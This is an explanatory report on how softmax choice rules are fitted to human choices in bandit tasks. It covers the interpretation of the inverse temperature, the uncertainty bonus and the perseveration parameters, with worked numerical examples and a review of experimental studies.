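# Softmax choice rules in bandit tasks: what the inverse temperature, the uncertainty bonus and the perseveration parameter measure

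## Bandit tasks and models of how values are learned

In a bandit task, a person chooses repeatedly between a few options and can learn how rewarding each one is only by choosing it. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine, and researchers often call the options arms. Psychologists and neuroscientists use these tasks to study how people balance collecting rewards against finding out which options are rewarding. To describe a person from their choices, they fit a model with a softmax choice rule, which converts the estimated values of the options into choice probabilities.

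Researchers interpret three parameters of that rule psychologically. The inverse temperature sets how strongly differences in value affect choice, and researchers take a low inverse temperature as a sign of random exploration. The uncertainty bonus raises or lowers the appeal of options the person knows little about, and researchers treat a positive bonus as directed exploration. The perseveration parameter represents a tendency to repeat the last choice regardless of the reward. All three depend on what the person has learned before each choice, so this section covers the tasks and the models of learning first.

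*Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* opens with the example of a couple deciding where to have dinner. They can exploit what they know by going to the restaurant they always enjoy, or explore by trying one they know nothing about. The meal at the new restaurant may well be worse, but they will learn something from it, which is useful only if they go out again. In most problems of this kind, nobody can feasibly compute the choices that would earn the most in the long run, so it remains an open question how people choose instead.

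### Three tasks

Daw, O'Doherty and colleagues (2006), in *Cortical substrates for exploratory decisions in humans*, had 14 people choose between four slot machines while lying in a brain scanner. The average payoffs of the machines drifted from trial to trial, which makes the task a restless bandit. Their *Supplementary Methods* give the design in full. Each person had 300 trials, in two sessions of 150. The chosen machine paid between 1 and 100 points: the computer drew a number from a normal distribution around the machine's current average, with a standard deviation of 4, and rounded it. Between trials all four averages moved, whichever machine the person had chosen, according to

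next average = λ × current average + (1 − λ) × 50 + random step

where λ is 0.9836 and the random step has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2.8. The first two terms pull each average towards 50 by 1.64% of its distance from 50. A machine that averages 80 points therefore loses about half a point per trial to the pull, and the random step is usually a good deal larger than that. Over tens of trials the machines change places. Someone who has stopped sampling a machine has no way of noticing that it has become the best one, so there is a reason to explore all the way through the task.

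The short two-armed bandit starts afresh every few choices. Witte, Thalmann and Schulz (2025), in *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality*, gave the same people all three tasks described here, with 200 trials of the restless bandit. Their two-armed bandit, based on a design by Samuel Gershman, had 30 rounds of ten free choices. Within a round, the average payoffs of both machines stayed fixed, both drifted, or one stayed fixed while the other drifted. Drift makes earlier payoffs less reliable evidence of a machine's current average, whereas payoffs from a fixed machine remain good evidence until the round ends. Earlier versions labelled the machines as fixed or drifting, but Witte and colleagues left the labels off, so participants had to work out how far to trust an old payoff.

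In both of these tasks, people choose freely from the start. They prefer the machines that pay well, so they learn most about those. Before long, the machine with the lower expected payoff is usually also the less familiar one. When somebody picks it, it is hard to tell whether they were looking for information or just made a mistake.

Robert Wilson and colleagues devised the horizon task to break this link. Zajkowski, Kossut and Wilson (2017), in *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random, exploration*, used a version with 160 short games, each with two new slot machines. Each game began with four forced choices, in which the screen told the player which machine to pick. In the [1 3] games, the player saw one payoff from one machine and three from the other. In the [2 2] games, the player saw two from each. The player then made either one or six free choices,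 and knew how many from the start of the game. One machine had an average payoff of 40 or 60 points, and the other machine's average differed by 4, 8, 12 or 20. Individual payoffs varied around these averages with a standard deviation of 8, but the averages did not drift.

The experimenter decides how often the player sees each machine before the first free choice, so at that choice, and only then, the amount of information about a machine is unrelated to how well it pays. Zajkowski and colleagues found that the correlation between which machine paid more and which one the player had sampled more was close to zero at that point and clearly positive soon afterwards. Most analyses of the task therefore use only the first free choice from each game.

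The task also varies the number of free choices. Players with only one choice left can't use what they learn from it, because the next game brings new machines, but players with six can use the first to inform the other five. In the [1 3] games, directed exploration therefore shows up as choosing the machine seen only once more frequently with six choices left than with one. In the [2 2] games neither machine is more informative, so choosing the machine with the lower average more frequently when six choices remain counts as random exploration. The original task kept the earlier payoffs on display, but Zajkowski and colleagues and Witte and colleagues both made their participants remember them, so in these versions a bad choice may come from a forgotten payoff.

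### Learning rules

Chakroun, Mathar and colleagues (2020), in *Dopaminergic modulation of the exploration/exploitation trade-off in human decision-making*, divide models of such choices into a learning rule and a choice rule. The learning rule describes how each payoff changes the person's estimates. The choice rule, which is some form of softmax in nearly all of this work, turns the estimates into probabilities. Researchers can combine any learning rule with any choice rule. Chakroun and colleagues crossed two learning rules with four choice rules to get eight models of the restless bandit. The learning rule strongly affects which choices count as exploration, because its estimates determine which choices are "lower-valued", and a sensible choice can look random if those estimates are wrong.

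The simpler of the two is the delta rule. Write μ for the expected value of an option, meaning the person's current estimate of its average payoff, and r for the payoff just received. The estimate for the chosen option then becomes

new μ = μ + α(r − μ)

The difference r − μ is the prediction error, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of it that the person adds to the estimate. With α at 0.3, an estimate of 60 and a payoff of 70 give a new estimate of 63. Estimates for the other options do not change. As the person keeps choosing the same option, its estimate becomes a weighted average in which recent payoffs count most. The latest payoff has a weight of 0.3, the one before it 0.21, and the one before that 0.147.

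With a fixed α, a person learns as much from the hundredth payoff as from the first. The delta rule also contains no measure of how sure the person is. To let uncertainty influence choice, a researcher must add a separate measure of it or change the learning rule.

The Kalman filter, a Bayesian estimation method, does the latter. The learner's belief about each option is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The uncertainty discussed in later sections is σ, which describes how well the learner knows the option's average payoff. This σ differs from σₒ, the spread of individual payoffs around that average. In the restless bandit, σₒ is 4 and the standard deviation of the drift, σ_d, is 2.8. One trial goes as follows.

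1. The learner chooses an option, receives r, and computes the prediction error: δ = r − μ.
2. The learner computes the learning rate for this trial, called the Kalman gain: κ = σ² / (σ² + σₒ²). It approaches 1 when the learner is very unsure of the option and the payoffs are reliable, and approaches 0 in the opposite case.
3. The estimate for the chosen option moves by that fraction of the error: μ′ = μ + κδ.
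4. The uncertainty about the chosen option shrinks: σ′² = (1 − κ)σ². For the options not chosen, μ′ and σ′ are the same as μ and σ.
5. Before the next trial, the learner allows for drift in every option, chosen or not: next μ = λμ′ + (1 − λ) × 50, and next σ² = λ²σ′² + σ_d².

Step 3 is the delta rule with κ in place of α. The last step has no counterpart in the delta rule. In it, each estimate moves a little towards 50, as the true averages do, and the learner becomes less certain of every estimate.

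Nothing drifts in the horizon task, so an ideal learner would skip step 5 and average the payoffs. If the learner starts with no expectations, σ for a machine equals 8 divided by the square root of the number of payoffs seen from it. In a [1 3] game, σ is 8 points for the machine seen once and 4.6 for the other; in a [2 2] game, it is 5.7 for both. Zajkowski and colleagues still allowed for drift in their model because they expected people to overweight the latest payoffs, and they found that people did.

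### A worked example

Take the restless bandit and a learner who knows the true values of λ, σₒ and σ_d. Suppose the learner chooses the same option on every trial. Each payoff removes some uncertainty and each interval of drift puts some back, and σ settles where the two cancel. That happens when

σ² = λ² × 16σ² / (σ² + 16) + 7.84

The fraction is the variance left after a payoff, and 7.84 is 2.8 squared. The solution is σ² = 15.4, so σ is about 3.9, and the Kalman gain at this point is 15.4 / 31.4, or 0.49. σ falls close to this value within a few choices. If it starts at 15.5, which is almost complete ignorance, it drops to 4.7 by the trial after the first choice, 4.1 after the second and 4.0 after the third.

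Now the learner switches to another option. Only step 5 applies to this one, and its σ² grows by the rule next σ² = 0.967σ² + 7.84.

| Trials left alone | σ | Kalman gain if chosen now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 4.8 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 6.1 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 8.2 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 11.2 | 0.89 |
| 50 | 14.1 | 0.93 |
| no limit | 15.5 | 0.94 |

After about eight trials, σ has doubled to roughly 8. Its growth then slows because λ is less than 1, and it levels off at the square root of 7.84 / (1 − λ²), which is about 15.5. This limit is also the long-run standard deviation of the true averages around 50, so a learner who has ignored an option for long enough knows only what is true of every option in the task.

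The Kalman filter and the delta rule differ mainly when the learner returns to a neglected option. Suppose the estimates for options A and B both stood at 60, and the learner has chosen A on every trial and still expects 60 from it. After eight trials without a choice, the estimate for B has drifted down to 58.8. If A now yields 70, its estimate rises to 64.9. If B yields 70 instead, its estimate rises to 67.9, because the learner is less certain about B and the gain is therefore larger. For an option chosen repeatedly, the gain stays near 0.49, so the Kalman filter is close to a delta rule with that learning rate.

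Given the task's parameters, σ, the uncertainty about an option, depends only on when the learner chose that option, not on the payoffs. In a restless bandit, σ is therefore close to a count of the trials since the learner last chose the option. This makes it hard to distinguish a person's attitude to uncertainty from a habit of repeating or switching choices.

The numbers also depend on what the learner believes about the drift. Danwitz, Mathar and colleagues (2022), in *Parameter and Model Recovery of Reinforcement Learning Models for Restless Bandit Problems*, fixed these beliefs at the true values, and Witte and colleagues did the same for the drift and noise. Daw and colleagues estimated most of them from participants' choices. Their best-fitting σ_d was about 51, while the true value was 2.8. This puts the gain above 0.99, which means the learner ignores nearly everything except the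 latest payoff. Either people greatly overestimate how fast the payoffs change, or the parameter reflects some other feature of their choices. In both cases, researchers compute the σ in the choice rule under assumptions and do not measure it in the participant.

### Fitting a model to choices

Fitting a model means finding the parameter values that make the observed choices most probable. The researcher picks candidate values, runs the learning rule on the payoffs the person received, and records the probability that the choice rule gives to the person's actual choice on each trial. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood. If three successive choices had probabilities of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.8, their likelihood is 0.224; random choice among four options would give 0.016. Over hundreds of trials the product becomes tiny, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead,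 which gives the same best-fitting values (Wilson and Collins, 2019, *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*). A computer then searches for the values with the highest total. The search can stop at values that are better only than nearby ones, so researchers usually repeat it from many starting points.

A researcher can fit the parameters separately for each person, but a few hundred choices are not always enough to estimate them all precisely. When Daw and colleagues tried it, many of the estimates were extreme. For their main analysis, they gave all 14 people the same value of most parameters, including the uncertainty bonus, and let only the inverse temperature differ between people.

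Most later work uses a compromise, hierarchical fitting. Each person has their own value of a parameter, drawn from a distribution that describes the whole group, and the researcher estimates the individual values together with the group's mean and spread. The less a person's choices constrain a parameter, the further its estimate moves from the value that fits that person best towards the group mean. Witte and colleagues found that this reduced outlying values and predicted held-out choices better than separate fits did. These analyses are usually Bayesian, so they give a distribution of plausible values for each parameter, and its width shows how uncertain the estimate is. Because estimates are pulled towards the group mean, each one depends partly on who else took part, which matters when comparing individuals.

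## The choice rule with all three parameters

Before every choice, the learning rule supplies an expected value μ and an uncertainty σ for each option. The choice rule combines them with a record of which option the person chose last. The probability of choosing option i is

P(i) = exp(β[μᵢ + φσᵢ + ρIᵢ]) / Σⱼ exp(β[μⱼ + φσⱼ + ρIⱼ])

where Iᵢ is 1 if the person chose option i on the previous trial and 0 otherwise. The sum in the denominator runs over all the options, including i. Chakroun and colleagues and Danwitz and colleagues both use this form.

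The expression in square brackets is the option's score, in points. It starts from the expected payoff. The uncertainty bonus φ adds points in proportion to σ, or subtracts them if φ is negative. The perseveration parameter ρ adds a fixed number of points to the option chosen last, and a negative ρ makes the person more likely to switch. The inverse temperature β then multiplies the score. The exponential function turns the result into a positive number, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1.

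When β is zero, every exponential equals 1 and all the options are equally likely. As β grows, the probability of choosing the option with the highest score approaches 1. That option may not have the highest expected value. Someone with a very high β and a positive φ would still explore, but with almost no randomness, picking an uncertain option whenever its bonus outweighed its lower expected payoff.

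Setting φ or ρ to zero gives simpler rules:

| Setting | Score for option i | What can influence choice |
|---|---|---|
| φ = 0 and ρ = 0 | μᵢ | Value only |
| ρ = 0 | μᵢ + φσᵢ | Value and uncertainty |
| φ = 0 | μᵢ + ρIᵢ | Value and the last choice |
| Neither is zero | μᵢ + φσᵢ + ρIᵢ | All three |

Each simpler rule is a special case of the full rule, or "nested" in it. With the best parameter values, the full rule therefore fits the same choices at least as well as any simpler rule, even if the extra parameters only capture chance patterns. So researchers need a further test before they keep a parameter. They can compare how well the rules predict choices left out of the fitting, or fit the full rule and check whether the extra parameter differs from zero. Flimm, Tuzsus and colleagues (2025), in *Recurrent Neural Network Exploration Strategies During Reinforcement Learning Depend on Network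 Capacity*, used both tests when they fitted a rule with perseveration, with and without an uncertainty bonus, to the choices of artificial neural networks.

### The rule as log-odds

The rule is easier to read as a comparison between two options, A and B. Dividing P(A) by P(B) cancels the denominator, and taking the logarithm of the result removes the exponentials:

log[P(A) / P(B)] = β(μ_A − μ_B) + βφ(σ_A − σ_B) + βρ(I_A − I_B)

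The left-hand side is the log-odds of choosing A over B. The right-hand side is the sum of three terms, one each for value, uncertainty and repetition. In the repetition term, I_A − I_B is 1 if the person last chose A, −1 if they last chose B, and 0 if they last chose another option.

With two options, P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−log-odds)), so the choice rule is an ordinary logistic regression on three differences. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance of choosing A, 1 means 73%, 2 means 88% and 3 means 95%. Negative log-odds give the same percentages for B. With more options, the log-odds equation still holds for every pair.

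### One choice, worked through

Suppose a person is choosing between two slot machines, A and B. They expect 60 points from A, which they chose last, with an uncertainty of 4. They expect 56 points from B, with an uncertainty of 8. In the restless bandit, the uncertainty is roughly 4 for a machine chosen on every recent trial and roughly 8 for one not chosen for the last eight trials. Let β be 0.29, φ 1.34 and ρ 4.11, the values Chakroun and colleagues report for one participant.

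Machine A's expected value is 4 points higher than B's. B's uncertainty is 4 points higher than A's, and this person values each point of uncertainty at 1.34 points, so B gains 5.36 points relative to A. A gains 4.11 points because the person chose it on the previous trial. Overall, A is ahead by 2.75 points, and multiplying this difference by the inverse temperature, 0.29, gives log-odds of about 0.80 in favor of choosing A.

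| Terms in the rule | A's lead in points | Log-odds of A | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value only | 4.00 | 1.16 | 0.76 |
| Value and uncertainty | −1.36 | −0.39 | 0.40 |
| Value and perseveration | 8.11 | 2.35 | 0.91 |
| All three | 2.75 | 0.80 | 0.69 |

Adding the uncertainty bonus alone would make B the more likely choice. Perseveration offsets most of that bonus, so the full rule gives a probability of choosing A close to that from value alone. Someone who saw only how often this person chose A in such situations could easily conclude that neither uncertainty nor habit affected the person's choices.

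The terms add as log-odds but not as probabilities. Perseveration adds 1.19 to the log-odds of choosing A whether or not the rule includes the uncertainty bonus. Without the bonus, this raises the probability of A from 0.76 to 0.91. With the bonus, it raises the probability from 0.40 to 0.69, nearly twice as large a change. The same increase in log-odds changes the probability most when the person is otherwise close to indifferent, so ρ doesn't account for a fixed percentage of choices.

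The same numbers also show when this person would become indifferent. B's extra uncertainty must be worth 8.11 points, enough to cancel both A's higher expected value and the pull of repetition. That takes a σ of about 10 for B, which a machine in the restless bandit reaches after some 14 trials without a choice. (This supposes that the two expected values stay where they are.)

### Only differences count

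Adding the same number of points to every option's score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. As *A new model of decision processing in instrumental learning tasks* points out for two options, choice depends on the difference between their values, weighted by the inverse temperature. Expected payoffs of 60 and 56 give the same choice probabilities as payoffs of 20 and 16 if the uncertainties are the same. The rule therefore cannot describe a person who takes more care when the stakes are high, or who cares less about a 4-point gap when it is a smaller fraction of the total.

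Uncertainty works the same way. If a person is equally unsure of every option, each one gets the same bonus, and even a large φ has no effect on choice. This happens at the first free choice of a [2 2] game in the horizon task, so researchers cannot use those choices to estimate φ. In a [1 3] game the uncertainties are 8 and 4.6 points, and a φ of 1.34 would favour the less familiar machine by about 4.5 points.

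A bonus for repeating the last choice is equivalent to an equal penalty on every other option, so the fitted ρ cannot show whether a person is drawn to the last option or reluctant to switch.

### Two conventions for the bonuses

In the equation above, the bonuses are inside the bracket, so β multiplies them along with the expected value. Other researchers give each term a weight of its own:

P(i) is proportional to exp(w_μμᵢ + w_σσᵢ + w_ρIᵢ)

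As long as β is above zero, the form with separate weights is the same model as the bracket form, with different parameters. Multiplying out the bracket gives w_μ = β, w_σ = βφ and w_ρ = βρ. Dividing the other two weights by w_μ gives back φ = w_σ / w_μ and ρ = w_ρ / w_μ. For the participant in the example, the separate weights are 0.29, 0.39 and 1.19.

Bonuses inside the bracket are in points of payoff, while separate weights are on the log-odds scale. A ρ of 4.11 means that being the last choice counts for as much as 4.11 points of expected payoff, and φ is the number of points of payoff that one point of uncertainty is worth. A w_ρ of 1.19 raises the log-odds of repeating the last choice by 1.19, whatever the size of the payoffs. If a researcher recorded the same payoffs as fractions of 100, ρ would drop to 0.0411, but w_ρ would still be 1.19.

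The letters in a paper's choice rule don't show which convention it follows. Wilson and Collins use separate weights, with β for value and a second inverse temperature for a running record of recent choices. *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning* also uses separate weights, but its φ is the weight on past choices. In *Signatures of Perseveration and Heuristic-Based Directed Exploration in Two-Step Sequential Decision Task*, φ is a weight on uncertainty but is outside the bracket. Uncertainty in that model is a count, such as the number of trials since the person last sampled an option. The model also has two weights on value, so there is no single β to divide by.

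Meder, Sterf and colleagues (2026), in *Dopamine depletion in Parkinson’s increases directed but not random exploration*, keep the bonus inside the bracket but use β for the uncertainty bonus. They divide the score by a temperature, τ, so 1/τ corresponds to β in this report. In *Beyond reward learning deficits*, a study of early psychosis, τ is instead a mixing weight, and β multiplies the sum of τ times the value and 1 − τ times a record of past choices, so the separate weights are βτ and β(1 − τ). Raising τ strengthens the influence of value and weakens that of habit at the same time.

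The choice of convention matters most when researchers compare people. Suppose a second person has the same φ of 1.34 and ρ of 4.11 but a β of 0.10, and faces the same two machines. On value alone, this person chooses A with a probability of 0.60, and the uncertainty bonus lowers that to 0.47. For the first person, whose β is 0.29, the bonus lowered the probability from 0.76 to 0.40. Both people would trade points for information at the same rate, but the bonus changes the first person's behaviour far more. If the two people instead had the same separate weight on uncertainty, 0.39, the bonus would shift their log-odds equally. The second person's φ would then be 3.9, so this person would give up almost three times as many points as the first for the same information.

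A claim that two groups differ in directed exploration can therefore hold under one convention and fail under the other. When Daw and colleagues gave all 14 participants the same φ but let β vary, they assumed that everyone traded uncertainty against reward at the same rate, while the effect of uncertainty on choices could still differ between people. Hierarchical fitting implicitly makes a similar assumption, since it pulls people's estimates towards a group average of φ under one convention and of βφ under the other.

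Converting published averages is also risky, because each person's w_ρ has to be divided by their own β before averaging. If two people both have a w_ρ of 1.2, but one has a β of 0.1 and the other 0.3, their values of ρ are 12 and 4, which average 8. Dividing the average w_ρ by the average β gives 6.

### When the inverse temperature is near zero

When β is exactly zero, the bracket form gives every option the same probability, whatever the values of φ and ρ. The likelihood therefore doesn't depend on either parameter. Wilson and Collins warn that a search for the best-fitting parameters will usually return a random value for one that has no influence on the likelihood. This value looks like any other estimate unless the researcher also checks its uncertainty.

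φ becomes hard to estimate even before β reaches zero. In the worked example, doubling φ from 1.34 to 2.68 lowers the probability of choosing A from 0.69 to 0.32 when β is 0.29, but only from 0.507 to 0.493 when β is 0.01. Distinguishing the last two probabilities would take several thousand choices of this kind, and a typical participant makes a few hundred choices in total. Danwitz and colleagues kept β above 0.03 in their simulations because they regarded choices below that level as entirely random.

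A low β does not always mean random choice, however. Suppose someone ignores the payoffs and repeats the last of two choices 80% of the time. With separate weights, w_μ is 0 and w_ρ is 1.39, the logarithm of 0.8/0.2. The bracket form can only approximate this, with a ρ of 139 if β is 0.01, or 1,390 if β is 0.001. An enormous fitted ρ may thus belong to a person with an ordinary habit of repeating and almost no interest in value. Separate weights suit such people better, but a researcher still has to check that the weights can be estimated separately from the data. In *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, the estimated weights on value and on past choices were not significantly correlated across participants, so there was no sign that one was capturing the effect of the other.

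### Adding another option

The log-odds of A against B do not depend on any third option, so the ratio of the two options' probabilities stays the same whatever else is available. R. Duncan Luce formulated this property, known as Luce's choice axiom, in 1959. A new option takes probability from all the existing ones in proportion to their previous probabilities.

The same parameters therefore produce more exploration when there are more options. With a β of 0.29 and no bonuses, an option that is 10 points better than each of its rivals has a 95% chance of being chosen against one rival, 86% against three, and 22% against 63.

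The axiom looks wrong when options are nearly identical. In the worked example, the person chooses A with a probability of 0.69 and B with 0.31. Suppose machine B had a second lever, and the person knew that both levers led to the same payoffs. If the rule counted the levers as two options with equal scores, the probability of A would fall to 0.53 and each lever would get 0.24. But the person has no new reason to leave A, so it would be more natural for A to stay at 0.69 and for the two levers to share the rest. Economists make the same point with a commuter who can drive or take a red bus. The commuter should not become less likely to drive because the company paints half of its buses blue.

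This is a minor problem in the restless bandit, because the four machines drift independently and none is a copy of another. Meder and colleagues' task has 64 options, the tiles of an eight-by-eight grid, and the rewards of neighbouring tiles correlate at about 0.6. If a patch of ten tiles and a single tile elsewhere all have the same score, softmax gives the patch ten times the probability of the single tile. Softmax therefore poorly describes anyone who first picks a region of the grid and then a tile within it.

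## What the inverse temperature measures

*Computational modelling of social cognition and behaviour*, an introduction to models of learning and choice, describes the inverse temperature β as the noisiness of a person's choices. *Interpretation of individual differences in computational neuroscience using a latent input approach* describes it as the weight that differences in value receive. Both descriptions fit the same equation, but they suggest different explanations for a low β. The person may know which option is better and choose erratically, or may not care much about the payoffs. There are several other possible explanations, and an ordinary bandit task cannot separate most of them.

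### Softmax as noise added to the scores

Someone who always takes the option with the highest score can still produce softmax probabilities if the scores vary randomly between choices. Suppose that before every choice, each option's score V shifts by an independent random amount drawn from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that statisticians use for the largest value in a sample. If the distribution's scale is 1/β, the probability that a random amount falls below x is exp(−exp(−βx)).

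Option i wins if its noisy score lands at some value x and every other noisy score falls below x. The probability density of that event is

β exp(−β(x − Vᵢ)) × exp(−S exp(−βx)), where S = Σⱼ exp(βVⱼ)

The first factor comes from option i alone, and the second combines the contributions of all the options. Integrating over every possible x gives

P(i) = exp(βVᵢ) / S

which is the softmax rule.

With two options, only the difference between the two random amounts matters, and it follows a logistic distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of π/(√3β). When β is 0.23, the standard deviation is about 7.9 points. A person with this much noise chooses the better machine 72% of the time when it is better by 4 points, and 99% of the time when it is better by 20.

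None of this shows that the noise in people's choices follows a Gumbel distribution. Normally distributed noise with the same standard deviation would give 69% and 99%, and telling the two apart would take a great many choices. The derivation also doesn't show where the noise comes from or whether it helps the person.

### The scale of the payoffs

A β of 0.23 means 0.23 per point. If a researcher divides all the payoffs by 100, so that they run from 0 to 1, every difference in value becomes 100 times smaller, and β has to be 23 to give the same choice probabilities. The person's choices are as random as before, because the standard deviation of the noise, now 0.079, is the same fraction of the payoff range.

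Values of β from different studies are therefore comparable only after conversion to the same units, and even then the same β can correspond to very different behaviour. In the horizon task, noise of 7.9 points leads to many mistakes when the machines' averages are 4 points apart and hardly any when they are 20 apart. A person may also judge payoffs against the available range, so that 10 points seem like a lot when all the payoffs lie between 40 and 60. Their β per point would then be higher in a task with a narrow range, even though the person had not changed.

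### The trade-off with the learning rate

Reinforcement-learning models typically pair softmax with the delta rule, as *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models* does in its account of them. In these models, changing the learning rate α can have the same effect on predicted choices as changing β. Suppose payoffs run from 0 to 1 and a person starts with an estimate of 0 for both A and B. If they choose A and receive r, their estimate for A becomes αr, and the log-odds of choosing A again are αβr. Only the product of α and β affects this prediction, so α = 0.1 with β = 10 gives the same result as α = 0.5 with β = 2. The second choice therefore can't show whether the person learns slowly but is very sensitive to differences between the estimates, or learns quickly and is less sensitive to them.

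Later choices can, if they follow different sequences of payoffs. The table gives the log-odds and probability of choosing A after several different sequences of payoffs from A.

| Payoffs received from A | α = 0.1, β = 10 | α = 0.5, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 (73%) | 1.0 (73%) |
| 1, 1 | 1.9 (87%) | 1.5 (82%) |
| 1, 0 | 0.9 (71%) | 0.5 (62%) |
| 1 ten times | 6.5 (99.9%) | 2.0 (88%) |
| 1 ten times, then 0 | 5.9 (99.7%) | 1.0 (73%) |

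Long runs of good payoffs are informative because the estimate approaches its ceiling of 1, where the log-odds can't exceed β. The fast learner nears that ceiling within a few choices and still picks B about one time in eight. A disappointment after a long run is also informative, because it halves the fast learner's estimate but barely affects the slow learner's.

More generally, after A has been chosen k more times, a payoff from A contributes αβ(1 − α)ᵏ times its size to the log-odds of choosing A. The newest payoff has an effect of αβ per unit, and each further choice of A multiplies that effect by 1 − α. To estimate α and β separately, a researcher needs enough choices to see the effect fade. If a task has short rounds, or if people nearly always choose the same option, very different pairs of α and β can fit almost equally well. An apparent group difference in β may then be a difference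 in the learning rate α.

Fixing the learning rule in advance removes the trade-off, but the fitted β still depends on whether that rule is right. If the person learns much more slowly than the researcher assumes, the model's estimates will change far more from trial to trial than the person's, and the fitted β will be too low.

### Rival readings of a low value

Even when the learning rate is known, a low β only means that the estimated values predict choices poorly, which could have at least five causes.

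| Possible cause of a low β | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The person varies their choices in order to explore | Choices vary more when new information will be useful later |
| The person lapses and presses any button | Mistakes do not disappear when one option is far better |
| Payoffs matter little to the person | Value has a small effect, but uncertainty and repetition have their usual effects |
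| The person learns the values imprecisely | The same mistake persists over several choices |
| The person uses something the model leaves out | The person chooses the same way when the same situation returns |

Researchers have traditionally preferred the first reading. *Expecting the unexpected*, a review of how children and adolescents learn under uncertainty, found that the inverse temperature was among the parameters that differed most consistently with age. It notes that the parameter could represent exploration or decision noise, and that the two are sometimes hard to distinguish. A β fitted to choices in a restless bandit has this ambiguity. The horizon task helps separate them because it varies how useful new information is.

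Weak interest in the payoffs is harder still to separate from noise. If value is the only term in the choice rule, choices depend only on the ratio of the payoffs' effect to the size of the noise. Halving the effect is then equivalent to doubling the noise, and no amount of data can distinguish the two. Adding terms for uncertainty and repetition can help. The participant in the earlier worked example had separate weights of 0.29 on value, 0.39 on uncertainty and 1.19 on repetition. Doubling this person's noise would halve all three weights. If the person instead cared half as much about the payoffs, only the weight on value would fall, to 0.145.

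When the bonuses are inside the bracket, the same two changes affect the parameters differently. More noise would lower β but leave the uncertainty bonus φ at 1.34 points and the perseveration parameter ρ at 4.11. Less interest in the payoffs would lower β by the same amount but double φ to 2.68 and ρ to 8.22. A researcher can use this difference to tell the two changes apart only if the person's attitudes to uncertainty and repetition have stayed the same, which the researcher usually has to assume.

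### Choice that ignores value

Under softmax, bad mistakes are much rarer than small ones. A person who sometimes chooses without regard to value makes both equally often. Computer scientists call a rule of this kind ε-greedy. With probability ε, the learner picks any of the options at random, and otherwise it takes the best one. Psychologists usually mix the random part with softmax:

P(i) = (1 − ε) × softmax probability of i + ε / number of options

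Suppose a person expects 60, 56 and 30 points from three machines and has a β of 0.23. Softmax alone gives choice probabilities of 71%, 28% and 0.07%. With an ε of 0.1, they become 68%, 29% and 3.4%. The probability of choosing the second-best machine hardly changes, but the person now picks the worst one nearly fifty times as often. A task therefore needs an option that is much worse than the others to measure ε.

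Leaving ε out of the model distorts the estimate of β. A person with a β of 0.5 who picks at random between two machines on 10% of choices will choose the better machine 84% of the time when it is 4 points ahead. Softmax alone would reproduce that rate with a β of 0.42. When the better machine is 20 points ahead, the person chooses it 95% of the time, which softmax alone would reproduce with a β of 0.15. No single β fits both rates, so the fitted value depends on how many easy choices the task contains.

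Dubois, Habicht and colleagues (2021), in *Human complex exploration strategies are enriched by noradrenaline-modulated heuristics*, built a task around this difference. On each trial, the player saw three trees and picked apples from them, and the payoff was the size of the apple. There were four kinds of tree, and any three could appear together. Two kinds had good average payoffs, and the player had already seen either one or three apples from each. The third was new, with no apples on display, and the fourth had a single apple that was smaller than all the others. The player made one or six picks, and all the earlier apples stayed on the screen, so forgetting could not explain a bad choice. Every trial occurred twice so that the researchers could check whether people chose the same tree again.

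Before playing, 60 volunteers were split into three groups of 20. One group took propranolol, which blocks some noradrenaline receptors, another took amisulpride, which blocks some dopamine receptors, and the third took a placebo. The propranolol group chose the bad tree less often than the placebo group and repeated their choices more consistently. Their fitted ε was also lower, by about 0.7 standard deviations. Amisulpride had no detectable effect on any of these three measures.

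The best-fitting model combined ε with a bonus for new trees and with Thompson sampling, in which the learner draws one possible value at random from their belief about each option and takes the highest. This randomness depends on value but also grows with uncertainty, so the winning model had no β. The second-best model had β and an uncertainty bonus, and ε was significantly lower under propranolol in that model too. In the third-best model, a mixture of the other two, the drug's effect on ε was only marginally significant. The finding that some randomness ignores value therefore does not depend much on the rest of the choice rule, although the size of the drug effect is uncertain with groups of 20.

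Dubois and colleagues call this behaviour value-free random exploration, but a lapse of attention would produce the same choices. They argue against lapses on three grounds. People chose the bad tree more often when they had six picks, a condition in which exploring is useful. These choices took as long as other choices. Earlier studies also found that propranolol does not affect the number of mistakes in other tasks. Their own data only weakly supported the first argument, because the increase in choices of the bad tree was barely significant and the increase in ε depended on the person's score in a reasoning test.

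A larger study by Dubois and Hauser (2022), *Value-free random exploration is linked to impulsivity*, has since strengthened the case that ε represents exploration. They preregistered their predictions and gave the task to 580 people online. The average ε rose from 0.099 with one pick to 0.134 with six. Lapses that are equally likely in every situation would not produce this rise. But people may simply take less care over the first of six picks than over an only pick, since they can make up for a bad one. The study also found higher ε in people who reported more impulsivity and more symptoms of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, which would make sense whether ε represents exploration or carelessness.

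### Errors in the estimates

All the models so far assume that people calculate the values perfectly and that randomness arises only when they choose. If people instead make small errors each time they update an estimate, those errors will also make their choices vary. A researcher who fits an error-free learning rule will count this variability as randomness in choice and estimate β too low.

The two kinds of noise produce different patterns of choices because a mistaken estimate stays in memory. Suppose the correct estimates are 60 for machine A and 56 for machine B, but noise in the update leaves the person expecting only 52 from A. They switch to B and keep choosing it for some time, because they no longer see the payoffs from A that would correct the error. If the noise is in the choice itself, the person may pick B once by chance, but their estimates still favour A, so they will probably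 go back to it on the next trial.

Lee, Rouault and Wyart (2023), in *Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty*, estimated learning noise and choice noise from the same choices. Their model was a Kalman filter with a random error in each update, proportional to the size of the prediction error, followed by a softmax rule. They tested two samples of 200 people each on a two-armed bandit and kept 154 and 142 after exclusions. The task had a reference condition, a condition with more variable payoffs, and a condition in which the average payoffs drifted. Models with only one kind of noise fitted worse in every condition.

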